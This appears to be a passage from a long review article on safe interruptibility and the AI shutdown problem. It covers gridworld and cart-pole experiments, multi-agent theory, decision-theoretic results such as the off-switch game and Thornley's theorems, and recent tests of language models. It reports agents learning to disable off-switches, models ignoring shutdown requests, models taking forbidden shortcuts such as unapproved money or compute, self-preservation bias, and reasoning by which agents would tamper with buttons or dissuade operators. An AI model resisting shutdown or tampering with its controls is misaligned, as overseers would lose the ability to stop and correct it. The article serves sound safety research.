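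There is little sign that anyone uses safe interruptibility as a method. Business Insider's reporter thought DeepMind would probably use some of the findings in its work. Perez examined the safety frameworks of the leading developers, including Google DeepMind, and found none that treats interruptibility as a design commitment. These are policy documents, so they can't show that DeepMind's engineers never used the idea. Many engineers use Q-learning, but for reasons unrelated to stop buttons. Recent authors mostly cite the paper as an early statement of the problem and as the source of the term.

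The meaning of "interruptibility" has since changed. Hudson's use is still close to Orseau and Armstrong's, but applies to goals. A corrigible goal is interruptible if the chance of an interruption never changes which actions are best. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* uses the term roughly as newspapers understood it in June 2016. Its guidance on interruptibility covers how to slow down, pause, isolate or terminate an agent, when to step in, and who should undo the damage, but not what an agent learns from interruptions.

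## Tests and extensions of the result

Orseau and Armstrong published proofs but no experiments. Over the next two years, Orseau and several DeepMind colleagues tested the idea in a small simulated warehouse, Richard Möhn tried to measure the effect of interruptions with a cart and a pole, and El Mhamdi and colleagues extended the theory to several agents. More recent tests concern language models, which developers usually train by methods the 2016 paper left open.

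### DeepMind's off-switch room

*AI Safety Gridworlds*, which has Orseau, Leike and Legg among its eight authors, presents a set of rooms, each posing one safety problem and measuring at most 10 squares by 10. An agent moves up, down, left or right and typically loses 1 point per step. In several rooms it gains 50 points for reaching a goal. The designers also keep a second score, hidden from the agent, to measure whether it did what they intended.

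The off-switch room is a warehouse with a narrow corridor, where the agent often has to stop to avoid colliding with workers. One square of the corridor has a 50% chance of triggering an interruption, which holds the agent there until the episode ends after 100 steps. A button elsewhere in the room disables the interruption, but reaching it makes the trip longer.

The agent earns more reward on average if it goes by way of the button. Suppose the direct trip takes 10 steps and the trip by way of the button takes 14. The direct trip earns 50 − 10 = 40 if the agent is not interrupted and −100 if it is, for an average of −30. The longer trip always earns 36. The designers wanted the agent to take the direct route anyway, so their hidden score counts only the episodes without an interruption, in which the direct route earns more. They call this an imperfect approximation of Orseau and Armstrong's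 definition. It could fail, for example, if the agent knew beforehand whether an interruption was coming.

The researchers tested two agents, A2C and Rainbow. A2C learns on-policy and adjusts its policy directly, while Rainbow learns off-policy and was developed from the Atari program that Orseau and Armstrong had not tested. The researchers trained each agent for 1 million steps with each of 20 random seeds, and dropped the worst quarter of the runs because A2C's training sometimes collapses. A2C learned to use the button. Rainbow ignored the interruptions, as the theory predicts, though the difference in the hidden score was only 4 points.

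Rainbow behaved this way only after a small change to its code. An interruption sends the agent up into a wall when it has chosen to go left, towards the goal. If Rainbow recorded the result under "left", it would learn that going left often gets it nowhere, and its estimate for the whole corridor would fall. The researchers had it record the result under "up", the action it actually took, so that its estimate for "left" depended only on the times it moved left.

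Off-policy learning is therefore not enough, because the agent must also know which action it took. Orseau and Armstrong had built this requirement into their mathematics by treating an interruption as a change in the agent's own behaviour, but an engineer who adds a stop button to an existing program could easily miss it.

The experiment goes beyond the theorem in some respects. Rainbow keeps its estimates in a neural network, while the proof covers only estimates stored in tables, and the chance of an interruption stays at 50% instead of rising as the agent learns. The agent can also disable its off-switch, though each new episode restores it.

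The test is weaker as a comparison of on-policy and off-policy learning, because A2C and Rainbow differ in many other ways. The researchers built a version of Rainbow with Sarsa's learning rule, which would have made a cleaner comparison, but they report its results only for other rooms. They also switched off a standard feature that lets Rainbow learn from the rewards of several steps at once. Those rewards depend on what the agent did next, so the feature makes Rainbow partly on-policy, and the usual version might have learned some of A2C's bias.

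*AI Safety Gridworlds* mentions other remedies. Riedl and Harrison had proposed continuing an interrupted episode in a simulation. Alternatively, designers could use rewards to teach an agent that disabling any off-switch is bad, but the agent would then have to apply the lesson to switches it had never seen.

### Where off-policy learning does worse

In another room, off-policy learning is a disadvantage. The agent gets 50 points for picking up a gold coin, which ends the episode, and 5 for drinking a flask of whisky on the way. After drinking, it moves at random 90% of the time. The designers wanted the agent to walk around the flask.

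Suppose the coin is 6 steps away through the whisky and 8 steps away around it. A sober agent that walks around earns 50 − 8 = 42. Q-learning estimates what the agent would earn if it always chose its best action, so it values the route through the whisky at 5 + 50 − 6 = 49. If the drunken agent takes 60 steps to stagger to the coin, it earns 5 + 50 − 60 = −5. The staggering doesn't change the estimate of 49 or the policy based on it, because Q-learning counts it as a departure from the best policy.

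Rainbow drank the whisky, but the version with Sarsa's learning rule learned to avoid it, because Sarsa learns the value of what the agent actually does, including its erratic moves after drinking. Rainbow also quickly learned to avoid the whisky when the researchers switched on its multi-step feature, which supports the suspicion that the usual version is not fully off-policy.

To a learning program, an operator's interruption looks much like a drunken stagger, because both replace the action the agent would have chosen. Designers want the agent to ignore interruptions when learning but plan around staggering, and neither Q-learning nor Sarsa can do both. For instance, a delivery robot with a worn wheel should learn to drive more slowly, but not to avoid streets where its supervisor tends to stop it. Its designers would have to mark which changes to its behaviour count as interruptions,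 as Safe Sarsa in effect does.

### An independent test with a cart and pole

In *Questions on the (Non-)Interruptibility of Sarsa(λ) and Q-learning*, Möhn tested how strongly interruptions affect the two algorithms in practice. He used cart-pole, a standard exercise in which a program moves a cart left and right to keep a pole balanced on it. In one version, the episode ended whenever the cart moved more than 1.0 units to the right of the centre, while in the other the cart could continue past that point. If the programs learned to avoid interruption, the carts should spend more of their time on the left in the first version than in the second.

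He ran both algorithms in both versions for at least 156 training rounds. Each round had 200 episodes of up to 500 steps, so a full set of runs could take more than 15 million steps.

| Algorithm | Mean position without interruptions | Mean position with interruptions | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sarsa(λ) | −0.056 | −0.116 | −0.060 |
| Q-learning | −0.074 | −0.160 | −0.087 |

Both algorithms kept the cart further left when episodes could end early, and the shift was larger for Q-learning, which is safely interruptible under the theorem, than for Sarsa. But the shifts were small. The standard deviations of the cart's position ranged from 0.37 to 0.49, several times the difference in the means.

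Möhn concluded from the first version of his experiment that interruptions noticeably influence both algorithms, but Armstrong found a flaw in the way Möhn counted. Möhn, posting as rmoehn on the forum LessWrong, explained that an uninterrupted cart can wander past 1.0 and come back, and the steps it takes after coming back add to its time on the right. A cart interrupted at 1.0 can't take those steps, so it would seem to prefer the left even if both carts had behaved identically up to that point. Patrick LaVictoire suggested ignoring everything after the first crossing, and once Möhn did this, he could no longer see an obvious push to the left.

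The second version uses ten times as much data, but he drew no conclusion from it. The distribution of Q-learning's positions stayed steady for six million steps and then began to change again. He couldn't explain some sudden jumps and listed his own programming mistakes among the possible causes. In a working note, he wrote that interruptions seemed to limit the spread of positions instead of moving them all to the left. His figures fit this. For Sarsa, the standard deviation was 0.37 with interruptions and 0.45 without them, and for Q-learning it was 0.39 with them and 0.49 without.

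Even a clearer result would not have tested the theorem. In the 2016 paper, an interruption changes the agent's action, and the agent goes on learning from the state it reaches. In this experiment, an interruption ends the episode. The program earns a point for every step the pole stays up, so it can miss out on 400 points if it is interrupted at step 100. This loss follows from the cart's position, whatever the program does next. The interruption is therefore a rule of the game, and a good off-policy learner should learn to avoid the right-hand side, as it would a cliff.

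Möhn saw the difference, and his next steps included adopting Orseau and Armstrong's scheme, in which interruptions switch the agent to another policy and become more reliable over time. Joel Lehman suggested two further experiments. One would add a way for the program to disable its interruptions, much as the off-switch room does. In the other, a second learning program would choose when to interrupt the first and be rewarded for making it behave badly. That would be a demanding test because, according to the theorem, the first program will learn the right behaviour however badly its operator times the interruptions.

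### Interruptions with several agents

El Mhamdi and colleagues found a problem that arises even if every agent uses a safely interruptible algorithm. They imagine two self-driving cars on a road too narrow for Bob's car to overtake Adam's. Both cars get rewards for arriving quickly and penalties for driving too close to the car ahead. Adam sometimes takes over and brakes, which slows both cars down, but he is afraid to brake when Bob's car is right behind him.

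Bob never interrupts his own car, but it still learns that following Adam too closely prevents the delays and is worth the small penalty. Adam can still use his brake, but he no longer dares to, even when there is snow on the road. Bob's car has learned from an interruption in another car, and it can't distinguish Adam's braking from any other event on the road.

Orseau and Armstrong's definition does not carry over easily, because it compares an agent with the best possible policy. When several agents learn together, the best policy for each depends on what the others do, and learning may never settle down. El Mhamdi and colleagues therefore define "dynamic safe interruptibility" by how the agents learn, whatever they end up doing. It has two conditions:

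- The agents must keep trying every combination of actions in every state, even though the probability that an interruption goes ahead rises towards 1.
- Given the present estimates, the state and the actions, the next revision of the estimates must not depend on that probability.

The first condition becomes harder to meet as the number of agents grows. The proof relies on steps at which all the agents explore and none of them obeys an interruption. Suppose the probability of exploring and the probability of ignoring an interruption both equal 1/log t, and an operator tries to interrupt every agent at every step. After a million steps, such a step occurs about once in 190 steps with one agent, once in 36,000 with two, and once in 7 million with three.

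The paper also gives a faster schedule, in which both probabilities fall in inverse proportion to the m-th root of the number of visits to a state, where m is the number of agents. This looks like a slip, because the chance of exploring would then fall as 1/n² and the sum of those chances would be finite, so an agent might stop trying some actions. Replacing the m-th root with the 2m-th root would repair the argument, and for one agent it would give Orseau and Armstrong's schedule.

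The second condition depends on what the agents can see. "Joint action learners" see what every agent did and keep a separate estimate for each combination of actions. Q-learning and Safe Sarsa are enough for these agents. Bob's car would keep one estimate for following closely while Adam's car brakes and another for following closely while it doesn't, so how often Adam's car brakes would not distort either estimate. The drawback is the size of the table, since ten agents with four possible actions each have more than a million combinations in every state.

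"Independent learners" keep estimates only for their own actions, and the condition fails for them even in a very simple game. Two agents each choose 0 or 1, and both get a reward of 1 if their choices match. The operator's interruptions make the first agent play 0 and the second play 1. Suppose the second agent currently prefers 1 and explores 20% of the time by choosing at random. Without interruptions, it plays 0 on 10% of steps, so the first agent gets a reward on 10% of its attempts at playing 0. If interruptions go ahead 90% of the time, that falls to 1%. The first agent can't observe the cause, so it lowers its estimate for playing 0.

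El Mhamdi and colleagues solve this by giving the agents a signal at the end of each step if any of them was interrupted, and deleting the interrupted steps from their records. Bob's car would then learn only from the moments when Adam's car was driving itself.

Deletion introduced a bias in Armstrong's example because the operator stopped only the episodes that were turning out badly. It is safe here because whether a step is interrupted is random and does not depend on what happens next, and the agents delete only the interrupted step. The remaining steps are therefore a fair sample of what each action leads to.

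The guarantee covers each update to the estimates, not the final behaviour, so interruptions might still push a group of agents towards one stable pattern when several are possible. The paper reports no experiments. The authors warned that a neural network might overfit to the states that interruptions push an agent into, and suggested training it more often on steps taken long after the last interruption.

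### What carries over to language models

Developers increasingly train language-model agents by reinforcement learning on outcomes, as *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026) notes. The model attempts a task, gets a score for the result, and becomes more likely to repeat what it did in its better attempts. The usual algorithms are policy gradients, a family that includes A2C.

A coding agent can have the same problem as the warehouse robot. Suppose it sometimes pauses to report its plan, and the operator sometimes cancels the task after reading the report. If the agent completes 50% of the tasks on which it reports and 90% of the others, training on outcomes will make it report less often, even though nobody rewarded it for avoiding the operator. The fix in Safe Sarsa doesn't apply directly when the agent gets a single score for the whole attempt.

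*RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* points to a limit on this process. It studies whether agents abandon a familiar action when the evidence no longer supports it. Training on outcomes moved them towards the action with the highest reward, but only if they already tried it sometimes. When the researchers made switching rare in a model's initial training data, reinforcement learning made it even rarer. The paper does not test shutdown, but if the same holds there, training would strengthen avoidance only in a model that already sometimes avoids shutdown.

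Language models also differ from the warehouse robot in a more basic way, because they can read a message saying they are about to be shut down and work out what it means for their task without ever having been interrupted. This makes them more like Omohundro's chess robot. In Orseau and Armstrong's scheme, the interruption policy takes over the agent's actions, while a model that receives a written request has to decide whether to comply.

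The recent tests measure that decision, not what a model learns from being repeatedly interrupted during training, so they neither confirm nor refute the 2016 theorems.

Other researchers now use "interruptible" in yet another sense, to describe systems that can still work well when interrupted. *When Users Change Their Mind* (2026) uses it for web agents that can cope when a user adds to, revises or withdraws a request partway through a task. *Are Large Reasoning Models Interruptible?* (2025) tests models by cutting off their reasoning or giving them new information midway, and reports "panic" in models told to hurry and "self-doubt" in models given an update.

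### Self-preservation or unclear instructions

Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind's interpretability team studied a test in which models had appeared to resist shutdown. In *Self preservation or instruction ambiguity* (2025), they gave Gemini 2.5 Pro a series of maths problems. Partway through, it received a notice that asking for the next problem would shut it down. They counted the model as compliant only if it asked for the next problem immediately, so even trying to hand in its answers early counted as a failure.

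| Instructions to Gemini 2.5 Pro | Compliance over 1,000 runs |
|---|---|
| No advance warning of a shutdown | 7% |
| Warning that a shutdown may come and that it must comply | 84% |
| Statement that complying takes priority over everything else | 100% |
| The same, with notice that a newer model will replace it | 100% |
| Original instructions, but with the shutdown after the task | 100% |

OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini also complied in all 500 runs with the clearer instructions. Rajamanoharan and Nanda concluded that the earlier instructions had not made clear to the model which one took priority. They also found that the model raised the possibility that the shutdown notice was part of the real challenge in a third of the failures without a warning and 89% of those with one.

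They argued that the test is too sensitive to its instructions to reveal a mild preference for survival. They did not claim to have ruled out such a preference, or that their wording would work elsewhere. The last row of the table is perhaps their best evidence, since a model that valued its own survival would have reason to resist both before and after finishing its work.

Several readers thought this missed the point. One argued that the model had recognized that shutdown would interfere with its goal, but had given more weight to an explicit order. Developers can't write an order against every harmful shortcut in advance, and longer training on difficult tasks may strengthen such reasoning. Another reader doubted that the original warning was ambiguous. If someone tells you to take a maths quiz and to let anyone take your pen, you don't hide the pen. One of the researchers replied that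 an escape room was a better comparison, because a player who hears that taking the key will end the game may assume the warning is part of the puzzle.

The two sides disagree about which kind of goal to fear. The reply to the critics distinguished a model that resists shutdown because of its current task from one that has its own goal, which persists across conversations. Developers could restrain the first by giving it better instructions. One critic answered that the danger is much the same if every new task leads the model to conclude that it should resist shutdown.

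Omohundro's argument supports the critic on one point, because his chess robot would resist shutdown just to finish a game, even without a lasting wish to survive. But the experiment supports Rajamanoharan and Nanda on the practical question, since clear instructions were enough to stop the resistance in three models in this setting.

### Rates in more realistic tests

Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko (2026), in *Instrumental Choices*, tried to remove the ambiguity. They gave ten models seven realistic office and computing tasks, each with an authorised procedure and a useful shortcut that the rules usually forbade. Only some of the shortcuts involved avoiding a shutdown, while others involved taking money or computing time without approval.

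The models took a shortcut in 86 of 1,680 runs, or 5.1%. Two Gemini models accounted for two-thirds of these cases, while GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 had none. When the researchers blocked the authorised procedure, the rate rose from 4 in 210 runs to 37 in 210. Telling the models that the task was critical made no difference. When the rules allowed the shortcut, models used it 7.6 percentage points less often if it no longer helped with the task.

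These contrasts suggest that models break rules mainly because it helps them finish the task, and only partly because instructions are unclear. Vague rules raised the rate by 4.8 points, but some models also took shortcuts under explicit rules. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues found no direct evidence of strategic planning against users, and they caution against treating their rates as estimates of risk in ordinary use.

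A test of judgement instead of action gives much higher figures. *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) measures inconsistency in how models decide whether a better candidate should replace an existing system. Most models showed a bias towards self-preservation, some at rates of 40% to 50%, though one Claude Sonnet model scored only 3.5%. The bias was strongest when the candidate was only slightly better. A model's judgement about a hypothetical replacement may not reliably predict how it acts when somebody tells it to stop.

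Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026), in *ShutdownMod*, tested the second more directly. They inserted shutdown requests at various points in recordings of agents at work and asked seven models to respond. The tasks came from two software benchmarks, SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench 2, and from SWE-chat, a collection of real developers' conversations. The models could check a digital signature to see whether a request came from the operator. Over 63,000 trials, the models failed to comply with 0.8% of the requests on SWE-bench, 3.6% on Terminal-Bench and 1.4% on SWE-chat.

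The signature check made a considerable difference. The researchers had earlier run a smaller set of trials without it. They had also hidden false requests in files that the agents read during their tasks. The correct response to a false request is to carry on with the task.

| Model | Failed to stop, with signature check | Failed to stop, without it | Stopped for a false request |
|---|---|---|---|
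| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
| Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |

These figures are for Terminal-Bench. Without the check, the models that stopped most readily for the operator were usually also the easiest for others to stop. Some apparent resistance is therefore reasonable caution about who sent the signal. Orseau and Armstrong avoided this problem by assuming that designers had already decided which signals count as interruptions.

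Suspicion explains only some of the failures. On SWE-chat, 61% of them came after the model had checked the signature and found it genuine. Biyani and colleagues classified the reasons the models gave, and in about a quarter of the SWE-chat failures the stated reason was that the task came first. When Kimi K3 was asked to stop because its budget was running out, it took the request as a reason to finish quickly. This resembles the conflict that Rajamanoharan and Nanda described, but here the request to stop was explicit and the model could verify it.

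The rates depend a good deal on the test. On SWE-chat, Qwen ignored 18.2% of plain requests to stop, but across all seven models only 0.3% of notices that the task had been cancelled failed to stop the model. The models may also have recognised that they were being tested. Two other models estimated, on average, a 94.8% probability that a SWE-bench transcript came from an evaluation, compared with 97.5% for Terminal-Bench and 78.8% for SWE-chat. Their average for transcripts of real use was 80.7%, close to the figure for SWE-chat.

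Biyani and colleagues also note that they measured only what a model does after a request arrives. An agent can act before the interruption in the examples of the off-switch room, the warehouse robot with a remote control, and Bob behind Adam's car. A model that persuaded its operator never to send the request would score perfectly on their test.

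## What academic decision theory produced on shutdown

University researchers have usually asked what an agent would have to want in order to leave its off switch alone, whereas Orseau and Armstrong studied what an agent learns when somebody keeps using the switch. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues gave an influential answer to the academics' question in *The Off-Switch Game* (2016), five months after the conference in New York. All four authors were at the University of California, Berkeley, though one, Pieter Abbeel, also had a post at OpenAI.

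### The off-switch game

The game has one human and one robot. The robot wants whatever is best for the human but isn't sure what that is, and the human can't write it down completely. The robot has an action in mind, and it moves first. It has three choices:

- It can act at once, bypassing the human.
- It can switch itself off, which is worth 0.
- It can tell the human what it plans to do, and wait. She then lets it go ahead or switches it off.

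Suppose the action is worth +1 to the human with probability 0.6 and −1 with probability 0.4. If the robot acts at once, the expected value is 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2. If it waits, and the human never makes a mistake, she will allow the action when it is worth +1 and switch the robot off when the action is worth −1, so the expected value is 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.6. Waiting is therefore the robot's best choice, which gives it a reason to keep the switch working.

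Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare this to a standard theorem that free information never lowers a rational decision-maker's expected payoff. The robot learns from the human's decision whether the action is good for her. If lightning switched the robot off half the time, the robot would learn nothing by waiting, and waiting would be worth only 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1, so it would do better to protect itself. The game also differs from utility indifference in that the Berkeley robot prefers to keep its switch, whereas Armstrong's AI of 2010 had no preference about whether the detonator worked.

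People do make mistakes, however. If the human makes the wrong choice with probability e, waiting is worth

0.6 × (1 − e) − 0.4 × e = 0.6 − e.

At e = 0.4 this falls to 0.2, the value of acting at once. Above that, the robot will bypass her.

How much human error the robot tolerates depends on how uncertain it is. If it were sure that the action was worth +1, waiting would be worth 1 − e, and any chance of a human mistake would make it act at once. The authors prove that a robot that is certain what the human wants will defer only to a perfectly rational human. They think this is sometimes the right behaviour, since a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool should not let the toddler switch it off.

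They also consider a human who errs less often when more is at stake. If the robot's beliefs about the action's value follow a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, waiting pays when

σ² × s > |μ| × c.

Here c is the probability that the human overrules the robot's best guess, and s measures how strongly her decision depends on the action's true value. The left side grows with the robot's uncertainty. The right side is what the robot would lose if she overruled it at random.

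Designers shouldn't simply make the robot as uncertain as possible, because a robot that learns little about its owner's wishes can't tell which action to propose. In "The Off-Switch Game", the calculated loss grows faster when the robot has more actions to choose from. The paper concludes that an overconfident robot will be hard to correct and an underconfident one will be ineffective.

### Objections to the game

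Hudson objects that the robot must already be trying to do what is best for the human, which nobody knows how to guarantee. The warehouse robot, for example, is not trying to do this. It learns nothing about its rewards from the operator's signal, so it has no reason to accept the signal. The Berkeley researchers acknowledge that a traditional agent, which takes its reward function for granted, has an incentive to disable its switch. They offer the game as an argument for building a different kind of agent, so Hudson's objection is about how much work remains and does not refute the theorem.

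*The Off-Switch Game* (2017), the published conference version, acknowledges a more awkward limitation. The robot can learn what the human wants only from her decision. Suppose she makes the wrong choice 10% of the time, so that waiting is worth 0.5. If the robot could disable the switch and then discover the truth by itself, at a loss of 0.05, it would expect 0.6 − 0.05 = 0.55. It would therefore disable the switch, even though its only goal was still to do what was best for her.

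Other researchers questioned how the game represents people. Wängberg and colleagues (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game*, thought the original assumptions about beliefs and errors were typically unrealistic. They worked out the robot's choice for any beliefs and any pattern of irrationality, and found that it depends on only five statistics. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, objected that the irrational human in that version deliberately picks the worse option, which real people seldom do. They rebuilt the game around a human who reasons as well as her limited abilities allow and a robot that learns from her choices. In this version too, if the human is imperfect, the robot will stay under her supervision only if it keeps track of how unsure it is about her wishes.

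In the original game, the human knows what the action is worth to her. Garber and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, gave the human and the robot different information. They found that telling either of them more can make the robot wait for the human's decision more often or less often, partly because the robot's choice to wait gives the human information.

The most serious difficulty is that the Berkeley robot judges whether its supervisor is competent. That is reasonable when the robot is a self-driving car and the supervisor is a toddler. But an off switch matters most when a machine is confident and wrong, which is when this robot has the least reason to defer to its supervisor.

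"The Off-Switch Game," a Berkeley paper, calls Orseau and Armstrong's results "complementary" to its own. But the two designs differ in what a robot should learn from being stopped. If an operator stops a delivery robot every time it drives over a flower bed, a safely interruptible robot should learn nothing from this, while the Berkeley robot should conclude that the operator likes the flowers.

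### Thornley's theorems

Academic philosophers took up the problem several years later. In *The shutdown problem* (2024), Elliott Thornley, who worked at the Global Priorities Institute in Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy, proved three theorems about agents that know they have a shutdown button and can interfere with it. He posted the first version on 7 March 2024, and *Philosophical Studies* accepted the paper on 8 April, eight days before the Future of Humanity Institute closed.

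He contrasts such agents with MuZero, a DeepMind program that plays games. MuZero does not represent the possibility that people could shut it down, and it could not stop them. Its goals therefore do not affect whether it shuts down, whereas a more capable agent's goals would.

Suppose an agent can leave its button alone, in which case somebody will press it with probability 0.5. It can also try to prevent a press, which lowers the probability to 0.1, or try to cause one, which raises it to 0.9. Thornley assumes that the agent meets six conditions:

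- Its preference between two prospects does not depend on what else is on offer.
- If it likes X at least as much as Y, and Y at least as much as Z, it likes X at least as much as Z.
- It thinks at least one step ahead.
- It prefers a better chance of the outcome it prefers.
- It does not mind how probability is divided among outcomes it regards as equally good.
- It does not care, for its own sake, whether it has tampered with the button.

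An agent that meets these conditions will reliably try to prevent a button press if it prefers what would happen without one, and will reliably try to cause a press if it prefers what would happen after one. In outline, the proof is that tampering changes only the odds of the two outcomes, so preventing a press raises the agent's chance of the outcome it prefers from 50% to 90%.

The agent would be safe if it had no preference about the button, but Thornley shows that a useful agent can rarely lack one. In his example, an agent has either a short life or a long one and discovers from 0 to 5 facts in it, which gives 36 possible pairs of one short life and one long life. To be useful, the agent must prefer more facts to fewer in lives of the same length.

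Suppose the agent is indifferent between a short life with 3 facts and a long life with 2. It must then prefer a short life with 4 facts to that long life, and a short life with 3 facts to a long life with 1. Each short life can therefore tie with at most one long life, so there are at most 6 ties. The agent has a preference in the remaining pairs, of which there are at least 30, and each preference could give it a reason to prevent or cause a button press.

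This argument assumes that the agent's preferences are complete, meaning that for any two prospects, it either prefers one or is exactly indifferent between them.

Interfering with a button usually takes time and energy, so the agent might not bother. Thornley's remaining theorem concerns how much it will give up to keep running. Suppose the fact-finding agent would rather discover 101 facts tomorrow than 50 today, and is indifferent between shutting down tonight and running for another day without discovering anything. It will then prefer finding no facts today and 101 tomorrow to finding 50 today and shutting down tonight, so it would give up a whole day's discoveries. A more patient agent would give up more, and designers usually want agents to be patient.

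Soares and colleagues had already shown that agents that maximise expected utility often have reasons to interfere with their shutdown button. Thornley's theorems cover a wider class of agents and specify when they will act on those reasons. Any agent that can be trusted with its button must violate at least one of the theorems' conditions, so the conditions are also useful as a checklist.

Thornley considered which conditions developers could remove. Armstrong's indifferent agents violate the condition about what other options are available, and Thornley thought this had some promise despite the faults that Soares and colleagues had found. An impatient agent would give up less to keep running, but would also be less useful. Designers could instead train an agent to dislike tampering, but an agent that learns not to block one person's path to the button may not learn that it also shouldn't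 build a decoy button or talk people out of pressing the real one. Even an agent with a general dislike of tampering might do it if it later saw an opportunity much greater than any in training. Thornley found no condition that developers could clearly remove while keeping the agent both useful and safe. He was then exploring whether an agent could do without complete preferences.

### Preferences between lives of the same length

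An incomplete preference is different from indifference. Someone might be unable to choose between a teaching job in Rome and a research job in Oslo. If she were exactly indifferent, an extra £1 a year for either job would make her prefer it. If she still can't choose after one employer adds £500, she has what Thornley calls a preferential gap.

Thornley proposes giving an agent such gaps between all lives of different lengths. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, gives the rule as "preferences only between same-length trajectories", or POST. The fact-finding agent would still prefer 5 facts to 4 when both lives are short or both are long. But it would have no preference between the short life and the long one in any of the 36 pairs, even if the long life contained 5,000 facts.

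Suppose the agent would have to give up one fact to disable its button. It would then have 3 facts instead of 4 if its life turns out to be short, and 8 instead of 9 if it turns out to be long. The agent compares only lives of the same length, and disabling the button is worse at either length, so it leaves the button alone.

Thorstad describes an attempt by Carissa Cullen, Thornley and colleagues in 2026 to train agents of this kind. The agents collect coins in small grids like those in *AI Safety Gridworlds*, and can press a button that makes the game longer. The researchers give each agent two scores. Its neutrality depends on the probability p of each length of game:

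neutrality = −Σ p log₂ p.

When a game has two possible lengths, an agent that is equally likely to choose either scores 1, and one that chooses the longer game 90% of the time scores about 0.47. An agent's usefulness is the average share it collects of the coins it could have collected in a game of the same length. The trained agents came close to the maximum on both scores.

Thorstad objects that this usefulness score hides a large loss. Suppose an agent can collect 1 coin in a short game and 100 in a long one. An ordinary agent will press the button and collect 100. A neutral agent will choose each length half the time and collect 50.5 on average, but it still gets full marks for usefulness because it collects every coin it can in whichever game it plays. He compares it to someone who reasons that he will be better off not paying his taxes whether or not he goes to jail, overlooking that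 not paying makes jail more likely.

Cullen and colleagues accept that their score does not measure usefulness in the ordinary sense. Their agents behave as intended, since the aim was to stop them from favouring longer lives. But Thorstad is right that designers often want a machine to keep itself running. A warehouse robot that has to recharge to finish a shift would be a hard case, because recharging lengthens its life.

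Hudson also expects a loss of performance and raises a safety problem. An agent that plans separately for each length of life treats even a tiny chance of surviving a shutdown command as if it were certain. If the shutdown mechanism fails one time in a million, the agent will prepare for that failure as carefully as if it expected it, and those preparations might be unwelcome.

### A narrower problem

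Thorstad's paper, which appeared in June 2026, is mainly about whether shutdown is as hard as Thornley and others suggest. People who worry that AI could destroy humanity often meet the reply that somebody would switch it off. To answer this, Thorstad argues, they need to show only that one particular problem is difficult. He calls it the catastrophic shutdown problem, and it is to design agents that

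- shut down on request when their actions would lead to an existential catastrophe
- do not try to prevent such requests in those circumstances
- otherwise pursue their goals competently.

This drops the physical button. It also drops the rule against causing a shutdown, because an agent about to cause a catastrophe might be right to encourage a shutdown.

He then argues that the existing evidence doesn't show that this problem is difficult. Omohundro and Bostrom argue that self-preservation helps with most goals. But an agent may have several goals, including some concern for people, and a catastrophe would defeat many of them. He adds that tests of language models don't settle the matter either, partly because the most thorough of them did not involve a task that could cause serious harm.

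That test, by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues, used maths problems and is the one Rajamanoharan and Nanda re-examined. The three most capable of the thirteen models tested resisted shutdown in 88% to 95% of runs, but clearer instructions reduced this to 2% or less for two of the three.

Thorstad's reply to Thornley relies on the difference between what an agent prefers in general and what it prefers once somebody has asked it to stop. His dog would rather eat something disgusting than drop it, but drops it when told to. Thornley's model leaves out the request. A sensible agent that is asked to stop before it chooses should take the request as a sign that carrying on might be dangerous.

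Suppose an agent values carrying on at 10 if all goes well and at −1,000 if it leads to a catastrophe, and values shutting down at 0. If it puts the chance of a catastrophe at 0.1%, carrying on is worth about 9. If an urgent request raises its estimate to 5%, carrying on is worth −40.5, and the agent will prefer to shut down. The off-switch game, which Thorstad cites, uses the same reasoning. Hudson's objection to the game applies here too, because an agent that cares only about discovering facts will count a catastrophe as a loss only if it leaves fewer facts to discover. Thorstad answers that anyone who expects agents to care so little about people must defend that assumption, and that the difficulty of making an agent do everything people want does not establish it.

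Thorstad makes a similar complaint about a 2023 theorem by Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar. They assume that training fixes an agent's behaviour only in the situations it encountered in training, and that every reward function consistent with that training is equally likely. In a new situation, any reward function that favours shutting down has a counterpart that favours some state the agent can keep returning to. If there are many such states, most reward functions will favour staying on. Thorstad replies that agents generalise from experience, and that a model that has learned not to steal garden snakes is unlikely to steal an albino one.

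Thorstad's criticisms are convincing as long as the question is whether humanity will survive. They are less useful to an engineer, who also wants an agent to stop when it is deleting the wrong files, because his narrower problem doesn't require that.

### Ranking obedience above the task

Two papers from 2025 propose to treat obedience separately from an agent's other goals. In *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, Aran Nayebi of Carnegie Mellon University first claims that no single reward function can make an agent meet all five of Soares and colleagues' criteria in every environment of a certain kind. In these environments, the agent can switch itself off, after which it gets no reward, or tamper with its own reward so that every later step gives it more than twice the normal maximum. Some catastrophic outcomes also give it a positive reward by mistake.

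Suppose the normal maximum reward is 1 per step, and each later step counts for 90% of the one before. An agent that doesn't tamper with its reward can then expect at most 10 in total. If tampering raises the reward to 2.1 from the next step onwards, tampering is worth 0.9 × 21 = 18.9, and an agent that switched off afterwards would lose the remaining reward. This argument depends heavily on the chance to tamper, as Ring and Orseau's 2011 paper did on the delusion box.

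Nayebi presents the result as generalising earlier work, including Orseau and Armstrong's discussion of interruptibility. The result does not contradict their theorems. In his model, the agent may choose to shut down, while in theirs the operator imposes the shutdown.

His remedy is to replace the single reward with five separate scores, in order of importance:

1. waiting for the human's decision
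2. keeping the off switch usable
3. telling the truth
4. avoiding irreversible effects
5. doing the task.

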